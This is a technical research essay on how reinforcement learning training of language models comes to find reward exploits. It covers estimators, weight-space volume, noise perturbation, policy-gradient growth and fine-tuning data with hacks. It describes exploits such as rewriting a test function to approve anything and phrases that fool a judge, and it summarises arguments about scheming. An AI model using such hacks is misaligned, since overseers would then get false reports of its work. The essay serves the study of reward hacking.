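Both estimators assume that the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Runs that use the same recipe with different seeds satisfy this, but the estimates then describe only what that recipe finds, and training strongly favours easy exploits. In EleutherAI's djinn experiments, which fine-tuned a model on examples of other exploits, roughly 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint contained only two exploits, both of relatively simple types. Four of the more complicated types did not appear at any of the first three checkpoints measured, though the model later used them often.

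*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant et al., 2026) provides a good test of how much a sweep can miss. The study trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Twenty seeds of ordinary reinforcement learning found only two strategies, one in nine runs and the other in eleven. Because neither strategy appeared in just one run, Good–Turing estimates a 0% chance that another run would find a new strategy, and Chao1 estimates that only two strategies exist.

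They then trained agents one after another, giving no reward for a strategy that an earlier agent had found. A strategy counted as the same if it used the same type of shot from within two metres. Ten rounds found the original two strategies and eight more, and one search that continued to 30 rounds found 19 in total. Some of these may be legitimate ways to score rather than exploits, but when Fuchs and colleagues first ran the method, six of its strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The estimate of 0% was still reasonable as a prediction about the next ordinary run, because a twenty-first run would probably have repeated one of the original two strategies. But it is weak evidence of what training would find once someone fixed those two.

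An early exploit can also crowd out others within a run. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments with flawed judges, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest "exposure" in all 12 of the main runs with an onset. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses per step, based on how often the starting policy produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it. Once one pattern fills most of a group of rollouts, another can gain only if the policy still samples it and the judge accepts it more often. In 24 of the runs, all nine onsets came from four of the 14 patterns. Most of the other patterns with enough exposure to be exploited lost to a stronger one in the same run, so a catalogue based on first onsets would have omitted them.

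Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that had won, and the policy exploited a different one. The first onset came only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the original winner won again. This is direct evidence that blocking one exploit may barely reduce how often training reaches any exploit in the set. However, they had added all 14 patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data, so it had more alternatives than an ordinary model would.

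The estimators don't work if an engineer patches each exploit as soon as training finds it, because each type then appears exactly once. This makes f₁ equal to n and f₂ zero, so Good–Turing gives 100% and Chao1 divides by zero, however many exploits remain. The rate at which new rounds succeed is more informative. In the 30-round hockey search, the first ten rounds all found a strategy, but only three of the last eleven did. Even so, each of the two searches found a strategy that the other missed. For a proper estimate, the experimenter has to run a new seed sweep after each patch and treat the patched environment as a new one.

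djinn's separate checkers would allow a more direct test of whether many narrow exploits make a broad target. An experimenter could train one set of seeds with each exploit open by itself, and another with a checker that accepts all of them. If each exploit alone reached onset in 5% of runs and the combined environment did so in about 74%, the exploits would be adding up as independent targets. A combined figure near 5% would mean that they hardly add up at all, perhaps because the same few seeds find whatever is available. With 60 runs for each of the 26 types, the single-exploit sweeps alone would take 1,560 runs, so it would be sensible to start with four or five types that differ in difficulty.

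## Sampling random weights and comparing them with trained outcomes

In an environment with 26 types of exploit and one honest solution, the odds of training reaching an exploit are 26 to 1 if every behaviour is equally likely. The volume hypothesis instead predicts that training reaches solutions with equal reward in proportion to their prior volume, which is the share of randomly drawn networks that implement each one. An experimenter can test this hypothesis by drawing some networks at random, training others, and comparing how often each exploit appears in the two groups.

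### Counting behaviours and counting weights

The best-known argument of the 26-to-1 kind is about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. Joe Carlsmith argued in a report that a schemer can have a very wide range of goals and still earn high reward, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific ones, so in that sense there are "more" schemers for training to find. Belrose and Pope (2024) objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise.

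Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of 19,999 answers to each of the others, so there are 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 such functions. Practically all of them get most new problems wrong. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but trained networks do generalise. Training can also find solutions that don't generalise. They cite an experiment that rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy and chance-level test accuracy, and were usually quite close in weight space to ones that generalise.

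They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives any event a 50% chance.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that one must count parametrisations (settings of the network's weights), not functions. Other commenters on the essay explained that simpler functions have more parametrisations, so counting parametrisations correctly predicts that networks generalise. One commenter then asked what counting still adds once functions are weighted by simplicity. Another answered that a weighted count is still a count, and that on any reasonable weighting the unwanted generalisations far outweigh the wanted ones.

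Hubinger's correction seems right, and it makes the form of the argument valid. But reaching the conclusion now requires estimating the volumes of the cheating and honest solutions. The corrected argument also assumes that training is more likely to reach solutions with larger volumes, which has to be tested by experiment.

### The comparison, exploit by exploit

Let G be the set of solutions that earn the same reward, such as the maximum, and let V(f) be the prior volume of a solution f. If we draw weights at random and keep only the networks in G, the share that produce f is

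s(f) = V(f) / Σ V(g),

where the sum runs over every solution g in G. Let q(f) be the share of trained networks that end at f, out of all those that reach the same reward. The hypothesis is that q(f) = s(f). An exploit with ten times the volume of the honest solution should then turn up ten times as often.

Scherlis and Belrose note that the probability of training producing a behaviour corresponds almost exactly to the volume of starting weights that lead to it. The hypothesis is therefore that a solution's own volume matches the volume of starting weights from which training reaches it, but the two can differ. In the toy environment with the log checker, the search never ended at the honest rule, even though always reporting, which earned the same reward, had only four times the honest rule's volume.

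To run the comparison on a small network:

1. Fix the network, the reward and the distribution of the weights, and write the rules for labelling each exploit before looking at any results.
2. Draw networks at random, discard those that earn less than the chosen reward, and label the rest.
3. Train other networks from starting weights drawn from the same distribution, stop each run when it reaches the chosen reward, and label the results with the same detector.
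4. Plot s(f) on the horizontal axis and q(f) on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, with one point for each exploit and one for the honest solution.

If the hypothesis is exactly right, every point lies on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. The estimated frequency of a solution seen k times has a relative error of about 1/√k, so an estimate based on four occurrences could easily be off by half. A solution that appears in only one sample belongs at the edge of the plot, as an upper bound on its frequency in the other.

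Suppose that 2,000 of a million random networks earn full reward, and that all 200 trained networks do.

| Solution | Random networks | s(f) | Trained networks | q(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 1,500 | 75% | 110 | 55% |
| Honest | 450 | 22.5% | 88 | 44% |
| Exploit B | 50 | 2.5% | 2 | 1% |

Every point is within a factor of 2.5 of the diagonal, but the honest solution turned up about twice as often as its volume predicted. Volumes can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the plot needs logarithmic scales, which make large errors look small. A factor of ten is a short distance on a plot that spans thirty orders of magnitude, but it is the difference between an exploit in 5% of runs and one in 50%.

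### A million trained classifiers

The largest comparison of this kind used classifiers and did not involve reward exploits. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million copies of each network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random batches of data, or with one of its variants. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 images. Each run stopped after its first pass through the data with no training errors. They then recorded the network's answers on 100 test images and treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible strings of answers as a different function.

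They couldn't draw the random networks directly, because practically none would classify 10,000 images correctly. Instead they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the outputs of random networks exactly when the layers are infinitely wide. It can be conditioned on the training labels, so every draw fits them. The probability of drawing a function f is then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

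where P(f) is the prior volume of f and P(S) is the total volume of all functions that fit the training set S. This is the s(f) of the previous formula, with "fits the training data" in place of "earns the same reward".

Across a million draws from the Gaussian process and a million SGD runs, the frequencies of the common functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. The frequencies from random sampling and training were also correlated in image networks of another design, in a network that classified film reviews, and with four other optimisers.

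The random draws and trained networks agreed much less when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Functions that appeared in both samples still made up 99.3% of the random draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The other three quarters of the trained networks had ended at functions that never came up in random sampling, and their average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the random draws. An idealised form of gradient descent, which takes infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network, also missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs.

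Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. If the volumes of two solutions differ by many orders of magnitude, the details of training are unlikely to reverse their order. Random labels make the volumes more equal, so the details of training matter more. If this is right, the hypothesis could usefully forecast outcomes for an exploit with a million times the volume of the honest solution, but not for one with three times its volume. There is also reason to be cautious about extending the main result to exploits, because the randomised labels, which push the network to fit mistakes, are the closest thing in the study to a flawed reward.

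### Later tests of the volume hypothesis

Later experiments mostly compared the average test accuracy of random and trained networks. This is a weaker test because two methods can have the same average accuracy and still favour different solutions, but a difference in accuracy does count against the hypothesis.

The name "volume hypothesis" comes from a 2022 paper by Chiang and colleagues, who drew networks at random until they found ones that fitted the training data. These generalised about as well as networks trained with SGD. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the similarity to a poor choice of starting weights. With each method, they found 2,000 networks that could tell 0 from 7 in 16 training images. The random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. Trained networks averaged 83.6% when their starting weights were drawn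 uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, and 96.3% when the starting weights were properly scaled. Large starting weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and training practically stops.

Peleg and Hein could test only small training sets, because the chance of guessing a network that fits the data falls exponentially as the set grows. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for counting rare states. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1. The algorithm keeps a running estimate g of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. At every step it flips a few weights and accepts the change with probability

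min(1, g(old combination) / g(new combination)),

then multiplies g for the current combination by a factor greater than 1. Combinations with few settings are therefore easy to enter, and no combination can hold the walk for long. Once the walk has visited all of them about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and starts the next round.

The table gives the results for the smallest network on handwritten digits. The random column gives the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that make no training errors.

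| Training images | Random | SGD | SGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The lead shrank in most of the other comparisons too, though for one network on clothing images it rose slightly, from 6.1 to 6.8 points, between 300 and 600 images. Mingard and colleagues had also found a tighter correlation as they raised the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000. So the hypothesis seems more accurate when the data constrain the network more. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is unclear, but it might be the number of different tasks on which a policy has to earn reward.

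The theory is also unsettled. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model, randomly guessed solutions generalise better as depth increases. Peleg and Hein's random networks, however, got worse with depth. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and concluded that SGD settles into a version of the random-sampling distribution modified to account for which regions training can reach.

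### Random policies on control tasks

Drawing policies at random is easy when the networks are small. Oller and colleagues tested random networks on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. They used three network designs, drew every weight from a standard normal distribution, and scored each network over 20 episodes. The experiment took less than 20 hours on one 32-core machine.

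The volumes varied greatly between tasks and network designs. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and a score of −110 counts as solved. None of the 30,000 networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) solved it, and the best scored −120. In a version with continuous controls, where 90 counts as solved, the best score was 0 for networks without a hidden layer and 96 for those with two. Adding bias terms generally lowered the scores. An exploit's prior volume could depend just as strongly on such design choices, so the random and trained networks must have the same design.

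Oller and colleagues trained no networks, and they call it an open question how well their score distributions predict what different learning algorithms achieve. Their procedure would need only two additions to test the volume hypothesis on exploits. An experimenter would score every random network with both the proxy reward and the clean reward, then train a few hundred networks of the same design and compare the share of networks that exploit the proxy in each group. The boat race game, where an agent can collect points by stepping on and off one tile, would be a good place to start.

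For exploits too rare to appear in direct sampling, the experimenter could use the Wang–Landau algorithm with proxy and clean reward in place of training and test accuracy. The reward would have to be very fast to compute, because Pakman and colleagues' runs on 300 and 600 images took at least 412 million steps per walk. At one second per step, a walk of 412 million steps would take 13 years.

### Noise around a pretrained model

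A language model with fully random weights produces only gibberish, and reinforcement learning doesn't start from such weights. The sampling distribution should therefore be centred on the pretrained weights.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled from such a distribution in a paper from March 2026. They add independent Gaussian noise to every weight and measure how often the score improves. If θ stands for the pretrained weights, s for the score on some task and m for the required margin, the solution density is

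δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ for each weight. They set σ to 0.005 and tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Between the smallest model and the largest, the share of perturbed models that scored at least as well as the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, the arithmetic game that Khalifa and colleagues adapted, it rose from 8% to 60%.

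These percentages are for m = 0, so they include perturbed models that only match the original's score. Noise that slightly raised or lowered the score at random would leave at least half of the perturbed models level with the original or better. Much of the rise with model size could therefore come from large models tolerating noise that wrecks small ones. Gan and Isola also report that the density increases with model size for improvements of at least 5 percentage points, which is better evidence of useful solutions nearby.

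Pretraining seems to place good solutions near a model's weights. In a small experiment with networks that predict the next value of a signal, Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of three versions. The noise had almost no effect on the untrained network. A network pretrained only on straight lines already predicted lines almost perfectly. When the network had been pretrained on several kinds of signal, its perturbed copies continued the same signal in many different ways, and some fitted it well. If language models are similar, random noise should be more likely to produce an exploit when the pretraining data contained behaviour like it.

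A higher score can also come from better answer formatting. Gan and Isola took a majority vote among the 50 best of 3,000 perturbed copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the gain came from fixing the format of answers that the original model already had right, and 12.3 came from solving problems it had got wrong.

### Measuring exploit density

To adapt the method to exploits, score each perturbed model with the proxy reward p and the clean reward c, on the same scale. The exploit density is the chance that the proxy rises by at least m while the clean reward doesn't rise:

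δ_E(m) = P[p(θ + ε) ≥ p(θ) + m and c(θ + ε) ≤ c(θ)].

The honest density is the chance that both rise by at least m:

δ_H(m) = P[p(θ + ε) ≥ p(θ) + m and c(θ + ε) ≥ c(θ) + m].

Suppose the proxy rises by 5 points in 80 of 1,000 perturbed models. In 60 of these, the clean reward also rises by 5 points, in 12 it doesn't rise, and in the other 8 it rises by less than 5. Then δ_H is 6% and δ_E is 1.2%, so honest improvements are five times as common as exploits. The results should list the eight mixed cases separately.

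Sampling error alone could produce this result. If the model passes half of its rollouts and the experimenter scores each perturbed copy on 200 rollouts, about 90 of every 1,000 copies will appear to gain at least 5 points even if the perturbations have no effect on performance. The experimenter can reduce this error by scoring the promising copies again on fresh tasks and counting only those that improve both times.

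Rare exploits are easier to measure with a detector. In the run_tests() environment, the starting model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of rollouts, or 0.18 times per 200 rollouts on average, so a perturbed model that did so ten times in 200 would stand out. Testing 1,000 perturbed models this way takes 200,000 rollouts, about as many as the 200-step training run imagined earlier, but requires no gradients. If none of them showed the exploit, the 95% upper bound on its density would be 0.3%.

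The bound would hold only for the chosen σ. Copies all behave like the original if the noise is very small, and all produce gibberish if it is too large. A suitable σ can also differ between models, so a comparison across model sizes should test several values of σ and report how much the noise lowers the score on ordinary tasks.

No study appears to have measured the density of reward exploits in this way. Gan and Isola measured performance on useful tasks, and the two later studies that examined their finding measured task performance or ordinary behaviours, such as answering in a given language.

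### What random noise finds

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. Their tests used the full procedure, which perturbs the model many times, keeps the best copies and takes a majority vote. On Countdown, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 66.6% to 90.8%. Perturbing just one component of the model's first block of layers recovered at least 85% of that gain.

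Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and altered the logits, the scores a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For each copy of the model, they added a random number to each token's logit and used the same numbers on every problem, so the copy consistently favored certain tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the procedure with random logits raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the version with random weights reached 74.7%. With equal numbers of perturbed copies, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six.

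Dufour and colleagues say that their results don't rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights. Also, most of their comparisons are between groups of 50 voting copies, whereas solution density describes single copies. But the results suggest that weight noise may work mainly by changing which tokens the model prefers. If so, an exploit density measured with weight noise could be little more than an indirect measure of the initial exploit probability. Running the same test with random logits would help to check this. If random logits produced the exploit just as often, there would be no reason to attribute its density to the geometry of weight space.

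One of their results also shows why the clean reward matters. On a task that sorts chemical reactions into ten classes, random logits gave 42.7% accuracy and random weights gave 39.4%. The models with random logits scored higher because they chose the most common class more often. On balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, they scored lower, at 26.7% against 29.7%.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the random search on 18 language models from seven families in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (November 2026). For each model, they sampled 300 perturbed copies, kept the 20 with the highest scores, and tested those again on held-out problems. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still beat the original in 12 of the 18 models. Averaged over all the models, a fifth of the selected copies still beat the original. This fraction shows how many apparent improvements disappear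 on new problems, but it isn't a solution density because it leaves out the other 280 copies.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether random weight noise produces some behaviours more easily because they are broader targets. They trained each model to show nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or returning the last word of the input, by adding one fixed vector to the internal activations at each layer. They measured how broad each behaviour was by how far they could scale and rotate its vectors before half of the trained effect was lost. They then searched for the same behaviours by adding random noise to the weights. The search succeeded for none of the model–behaviour pairs in the narrowest quarter and 17% of those in the broadest quarter.

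This is the most direct evidence so far that random noise tends to find broad targets. The three narrowest behaviours never appeared in the random search in any model, even though training on examples had already produced the states around which Gröger and colleagues measured them. A random search could likewise measure an exploit's density as zero when training could still reach it.

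## Why weight-space volume can mispredict what reinforcement learning reaches

Reinforcement learning updates a policy using only the rollouts that the policy samples. An exploit can therefore fill a large part of weight space without affecting a training run, if the policy never tries it. The first batch may also contain an exploit that fills only a tiny part of weight space, if the starting model already does something similar.

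Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact update for a policy that makes a single decision. Each action a has an adjustable score θ(a), called its logit, and a softmax policy picks the action with a probability π(a) proportional to e^θ(a). One step along the gradient changes the logit by

η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄),

where η is the learning rate, r(a) the action's reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Because of the factor π(a), an action that the policy picks once in a billion attempts gets almost no push, however high its reward. The number of weight settings that would produce the action doesn't appear in the formula.

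A reinforcement learner has to produce the rewarded behaviour by chance before it can learn from it, whereas a classifier is given the correct label from the start. This is one reason to be careful with evidence from classifiers. The usual loss function raises the logit of the correct label by η(1 − π(a)), so the increase is largest when the classifier gives that label almost no probability. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained therefore always had a gradient towards fitting the data, and volume could influence which of the many fitting functions they reached.

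Suppose exploit A has a million times the prior volume of exploit B, but the starting policy produces A once in a trillion rollouts and B once in a thousand. A run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts each would sample B about 100 times, but would have a one in ten million chance of sampling A. Measuring solution density around the pretrained weights avoids part of this problem, but it still measures the behavior of nearby policies, which may differ from what the current policy samples.

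### Discovery

An exploit with probability p per rollout has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n rollouts. For p = 0.00001 and n = 400 × 256 = 102,400, this is 64%. In the same run, an exploit ten times as common is almost certain to appear, and one ten times as rare has a 10% chance.

The formula assumes p stays constant, but training on other behaviour can change it. If learning the honest task halved p every 50 steps, the chance of seeing the exploit in those 400 steps would drop to 17%, and if it doubled p instead, the chance would be nearly 100%. An increase is plausible when honest solutions share a component with the exploit. For example, a model that has learned to write its own run_tests() needs only a small change to write one that approves anything.

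For reinforcement learning to reach an exploit, the exploit must also be rewarded when it appears. Lyu and colleagues account for this by measuring exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per step that contain the exploit. To test this measure, they trained policies with two planted patterns each. In one run, the starting policy claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed its answer in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. The policy made a vague appeal to theorems in only 0.6% of responses, but the judge accepted that 90% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the exposures were 3.3 and 1.4, and the policy exploited the "algorithms" pattern first. In another pair, the policy exploited the less common pattern first because the judge accepted it three times as often. In all six runs of this kind, the policy first exploited the pattern with the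 higher exposure.

One rewarded example is rarely enough for training to reach an exploit. In the main runs, the winning patterns had each collected at least 234 rewarded responses before onset. An exploit with p = 0.00001 would appear about once in 102,400 rollouts. Its 64% chance of appearing at least once is only the chance that growth can begin, and the reach frequency could be far lower.

### Growth

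Imagine a policy that can only choose between an honest answer and an exploit that earns Δ more. If p is the probability of the exploit, the average reward is pΔ above the honest reward. By Mei and colleagues' formula, each step raises the exploit's logit by ηΔp(1 − p) and lowers the honest logit by the same amount. The log-odds of the exploit, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between the two logits, so they grow by 2ηΔp(1 − p) per step. In terms of p itself, this means

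dp/dt = 2ηΔ p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, the right-hand side is about 2ηΔp², which gives 1/p = 1/p₀ − 2ηΔt. The exploit therefore takes over after roughly 1/(2ηΔp₀) steps. If the starting probability p₀ is ten times lower, this takes ten times as long.

The natural gradient removes most of this delay. It multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in the logits affects the policy's probabilities. This cancels the factor π(a), so the log-odds grow by ηΔ at every step, and

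dp/dt = ηΔ p(1 − p).

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) identifies this as the replicator equation, which describes how a fitter type spreads through a population. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that for a softmax policy, the natural gradient amounts to multiplicative weights, a classical method that multiplies each action's probability by a factor based on how well the action does. The time until p reaches one half is log((1 − p₀)/p₀)/(ηΔ), or about log(1/p₀)/(ηΔ) for a rare exploit.

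The table gives the time for p to reach one half in both cases, in units of 1/(ηΔ) steps.

| Starting probability | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.01% | 5,009 | 9.2 |
| 0.001% | 50,011 | 11.5 |

Language-model training fits neither column exactly. GRPO gives a large weight to an exploit that is the only rewarded rollout in its group, but that weight doesn't make the policy more likely to sample the exploit in the first place. As long as the exploit seldom appears twice in one group, the average update toward it is still proportional to p, so the wait should grow roughly as 1/p.

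Lyu and colleagues' results match this well. On a logarithmic plot of onset step against exposure, the 12 first onsets had a slope of −1.03. A slope of −1 would mean that halving the exposure doubles the wait. The same line may explain why the policy never exploited the natural patterns without fine-tuning. The patterns' combined exposure was below 0.03 rewarded responses per step. At 0.03, the line predicts an onset after about 10,000 steps, and the runs lasted only 300. That estimate is far outside the range of the data, but the control runs were too short to distinguish an exploit that takes 10,000 steps from one that training never reaches.

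Both growth formulas use the exact gradient, which averages over all actions. In practice, a policy learns from sampled actions, and it may stop sampling the exploit before learning that the exploit earns more reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that a policy trained with the natural gradient can pick the worse of two actions forever. This can happen when the algorithm compares each reward with a baseline that is too low, because even the worse action's reward then exceeds the baseline, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat that action. With a baseline of −1, a step size of 0.1 and a better action that starts at 1% probability, the paper's formula gives at least a 90% chance that the policy never tries the better action.

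*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves more generally that an algorithm is certain to end at the best action only if its policy changes slowly when it repeatedly samples worse ones. So a method that quickly amplifies an exploit once it is found may also be more likely to miss it. GRPO is less prone to this problem because its baseline is the group's average reward, so a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward produces no update. Sampling still makes runs of the same recipe diverge. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes training with the sampled natural gradient as replicator growth plus random diffusion, and this diffusion is one reason onset varies between seeds.

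### Competition from honest solutions

An exploit that earns more than the honest solution can still be slow to take over if the honest solution starts with a higher probability. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions that earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy starts with a 5% probability on the best action and 1% on the second-best, it gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. With those two probabilities swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps, because the second-best action's probability grows first and the best action then has only a small advantage over it.

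In the run_tests() environment, the exploit and the honest solution earn the same reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that the natural gradient preserves the ratio between options with equal reward. If a model solves a problem honestly in 50% of rollouts and uses the exploit in 0.1%, natural-gradient training removes the failures but leaves 500 honest solutions for every exploit. The plain gradient increases this ratio, because the more common option gets the larger update.

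*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a similar rule for a version of GRPO that penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. For each prompt, an update multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by one factor for all rewarded outputs and by another for all unrewarded ones. The ratio of exploits to honest solutions among the rewarded outputs therefore stays the same as in the reference policy. If the model never solves a problem honestly, exploits are the only rewarded outputs from the start and can come to make up all of its outputs on that problem.

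These results treat each problem separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for every problem. An exploit it learns on the hard problems can therefore spread to ones it would otherwise have solved.

### The keyword experiments

Prime Intellect's keyword environment separates the effects of initial frequency and task difficulty. The reward is

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score,

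where the visible score measures how well the response follows the prompt's instructions, the hidden score is 1 if the response contains the keyword, and w is the weight of the hidden score. For the series on initial frequency, which ran from "Tuesday" in 0.16% of responses to "Whisper" in 84%, the prompt simply asked for a story about an ancient forest.

When the word started in 7.8% of responses, training took 11 steps to bring it to half of them. It took 18 steps from a starting rate of 1.6% and 44 from 0.47%. Each halving of the starting rate, p, added about three steps between the first two rates, consistent with growth like log(1/p), and about 15 between the last two. Prime Intellect's figures therefore show the wait growing faster below 1%, closer to 1/p, although it describes the relationship as flattening there. The change comes near 0.8%, the rate at which a step of 128 responses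 contains one example of the word on average. Below that rate, the model often trains on a batch with no examples.

Prime Intellect doesn't state how many seeds it used for this small model, so each word's figure probably comes from one run. The starting rates are also uncertain. All six are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests Prime Intellect counted the words in 640 responses. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once and "Ocean" three times, and one appearance is compatible with any true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

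In the series on difficulty, the keyword was "silver" and the prompt set nine formal requirements, such as using no commas. Prime Intellect varied only how the visible score depended on these requirements.

| How the visible score works | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Response must meet every requirement | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
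| Response must meet any one requirement | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rises from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The keyword spread fastest when the visible score could not improve, either because the task was impossible or because the model had already mastered it. GRPO's arithmetic would explain this. If every response in a group has the same visible score, subtracting the mean removes that score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the hidden bonus's weight, w. Even a tiny hidden bonus then has its full effect. A run from another experiment, with apparently the same set-up as the 58-step run, took 64 steps, so differences of a few steps could be chance.

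Prime Intellect tried to block the keyword "silver" by adding a rule that no word could contain the letter "v". The rule made a high visible score harder to reach in general, and the keyword spread more.

Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation on easy problems, whereas Prime Intellect's model quickly learned to use the keyword on easy tasks. This is probably because fooling the judge brings the same reward as a correct answer, so a policy that already solves the problem gains nothing by cheating, while the keyword adds reward even to a perfect visible score. Easy tasks may therefore protect against exploits that replace the honest solution, but not against those that add a bonus to it.

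The size of such a bonus may matter less than expected. In the CHERRL environment, Wang and colleagues varied the bonus for a fixed format from 0.3 to 1.0, and the format spread equally slowly each time. GRPO's normalisation may partly explain this, since it can reduce the effect of a larger bonus.

### Cheating examples in fine-tuning data

In the arithmetic game Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues kept the same loophole but changed the starting policy. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test, as a developer without access to the true reward might do. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were hacks, which o4-mini sometimes wrote when it could not find an answer.

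After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack before, hack on 96% of problems when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85% with ordinary sampling. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero, and the model reached a higher true reward than with any other countermeasure they tried.

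This comparison is strong evidence against using prior volume to forecast what reinforcement learning reaches. Both runs used the same network design, so each exploit had the same prior volume in both. The examples, fewer than 200 in all, changed what the policy was likely to sample. Even a hack rate that looks like zero on a graph can be enough for training to reach an exploit. At a rate of 0.1%, a run with 256 rollouts per step would sample about 26 hacks in its first 100 steps.

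The examples may also have determined which kind of exploit the model used. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test in nearly all its hacks, as o4-mini had sometimes done. The 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target number. These are different models, however, so the examples may not be the only cause.

Not every model responded to such a small dose. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models given higher doses started hacking earlier. Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% hacking regardless of the dose, but Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the lowest dose and roughly 50% with the higher ones.

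### When a higher initial rate brings a later onset

Across 325 runs, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate can take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. This can be consistent with the results above because the comparisons are different. Prime Intellect changed the keyword and kept the model and prompt the same, and Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a single run, so in each case the exploits faced the same competition from honest answers. Two starting policies, however, may differ in how well they solve the tasks as well as in how often they cheat.

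Differences in competition from legitimate solutions can outweigh differences in the initial exploit rate. If a share q of a policy's rollouts earns full reward and the rest earn nothing, GRPO gives each rewarded rollout a weight of about √((1 − q)/q). Suppose one policy exploits 1% of the time and solves 80% of problems, so q is 81% and the weight is 0.48. Another exploits only 0.3% of the time and solves 10%, so q is 10.3% and the weight is 2.95. Multiplying each weight by the exploit rate gives 0.0048 for the first policy and 0.0089 for the second, so the policy that initially exploits less often gets nearly twice the push towards exploiting.

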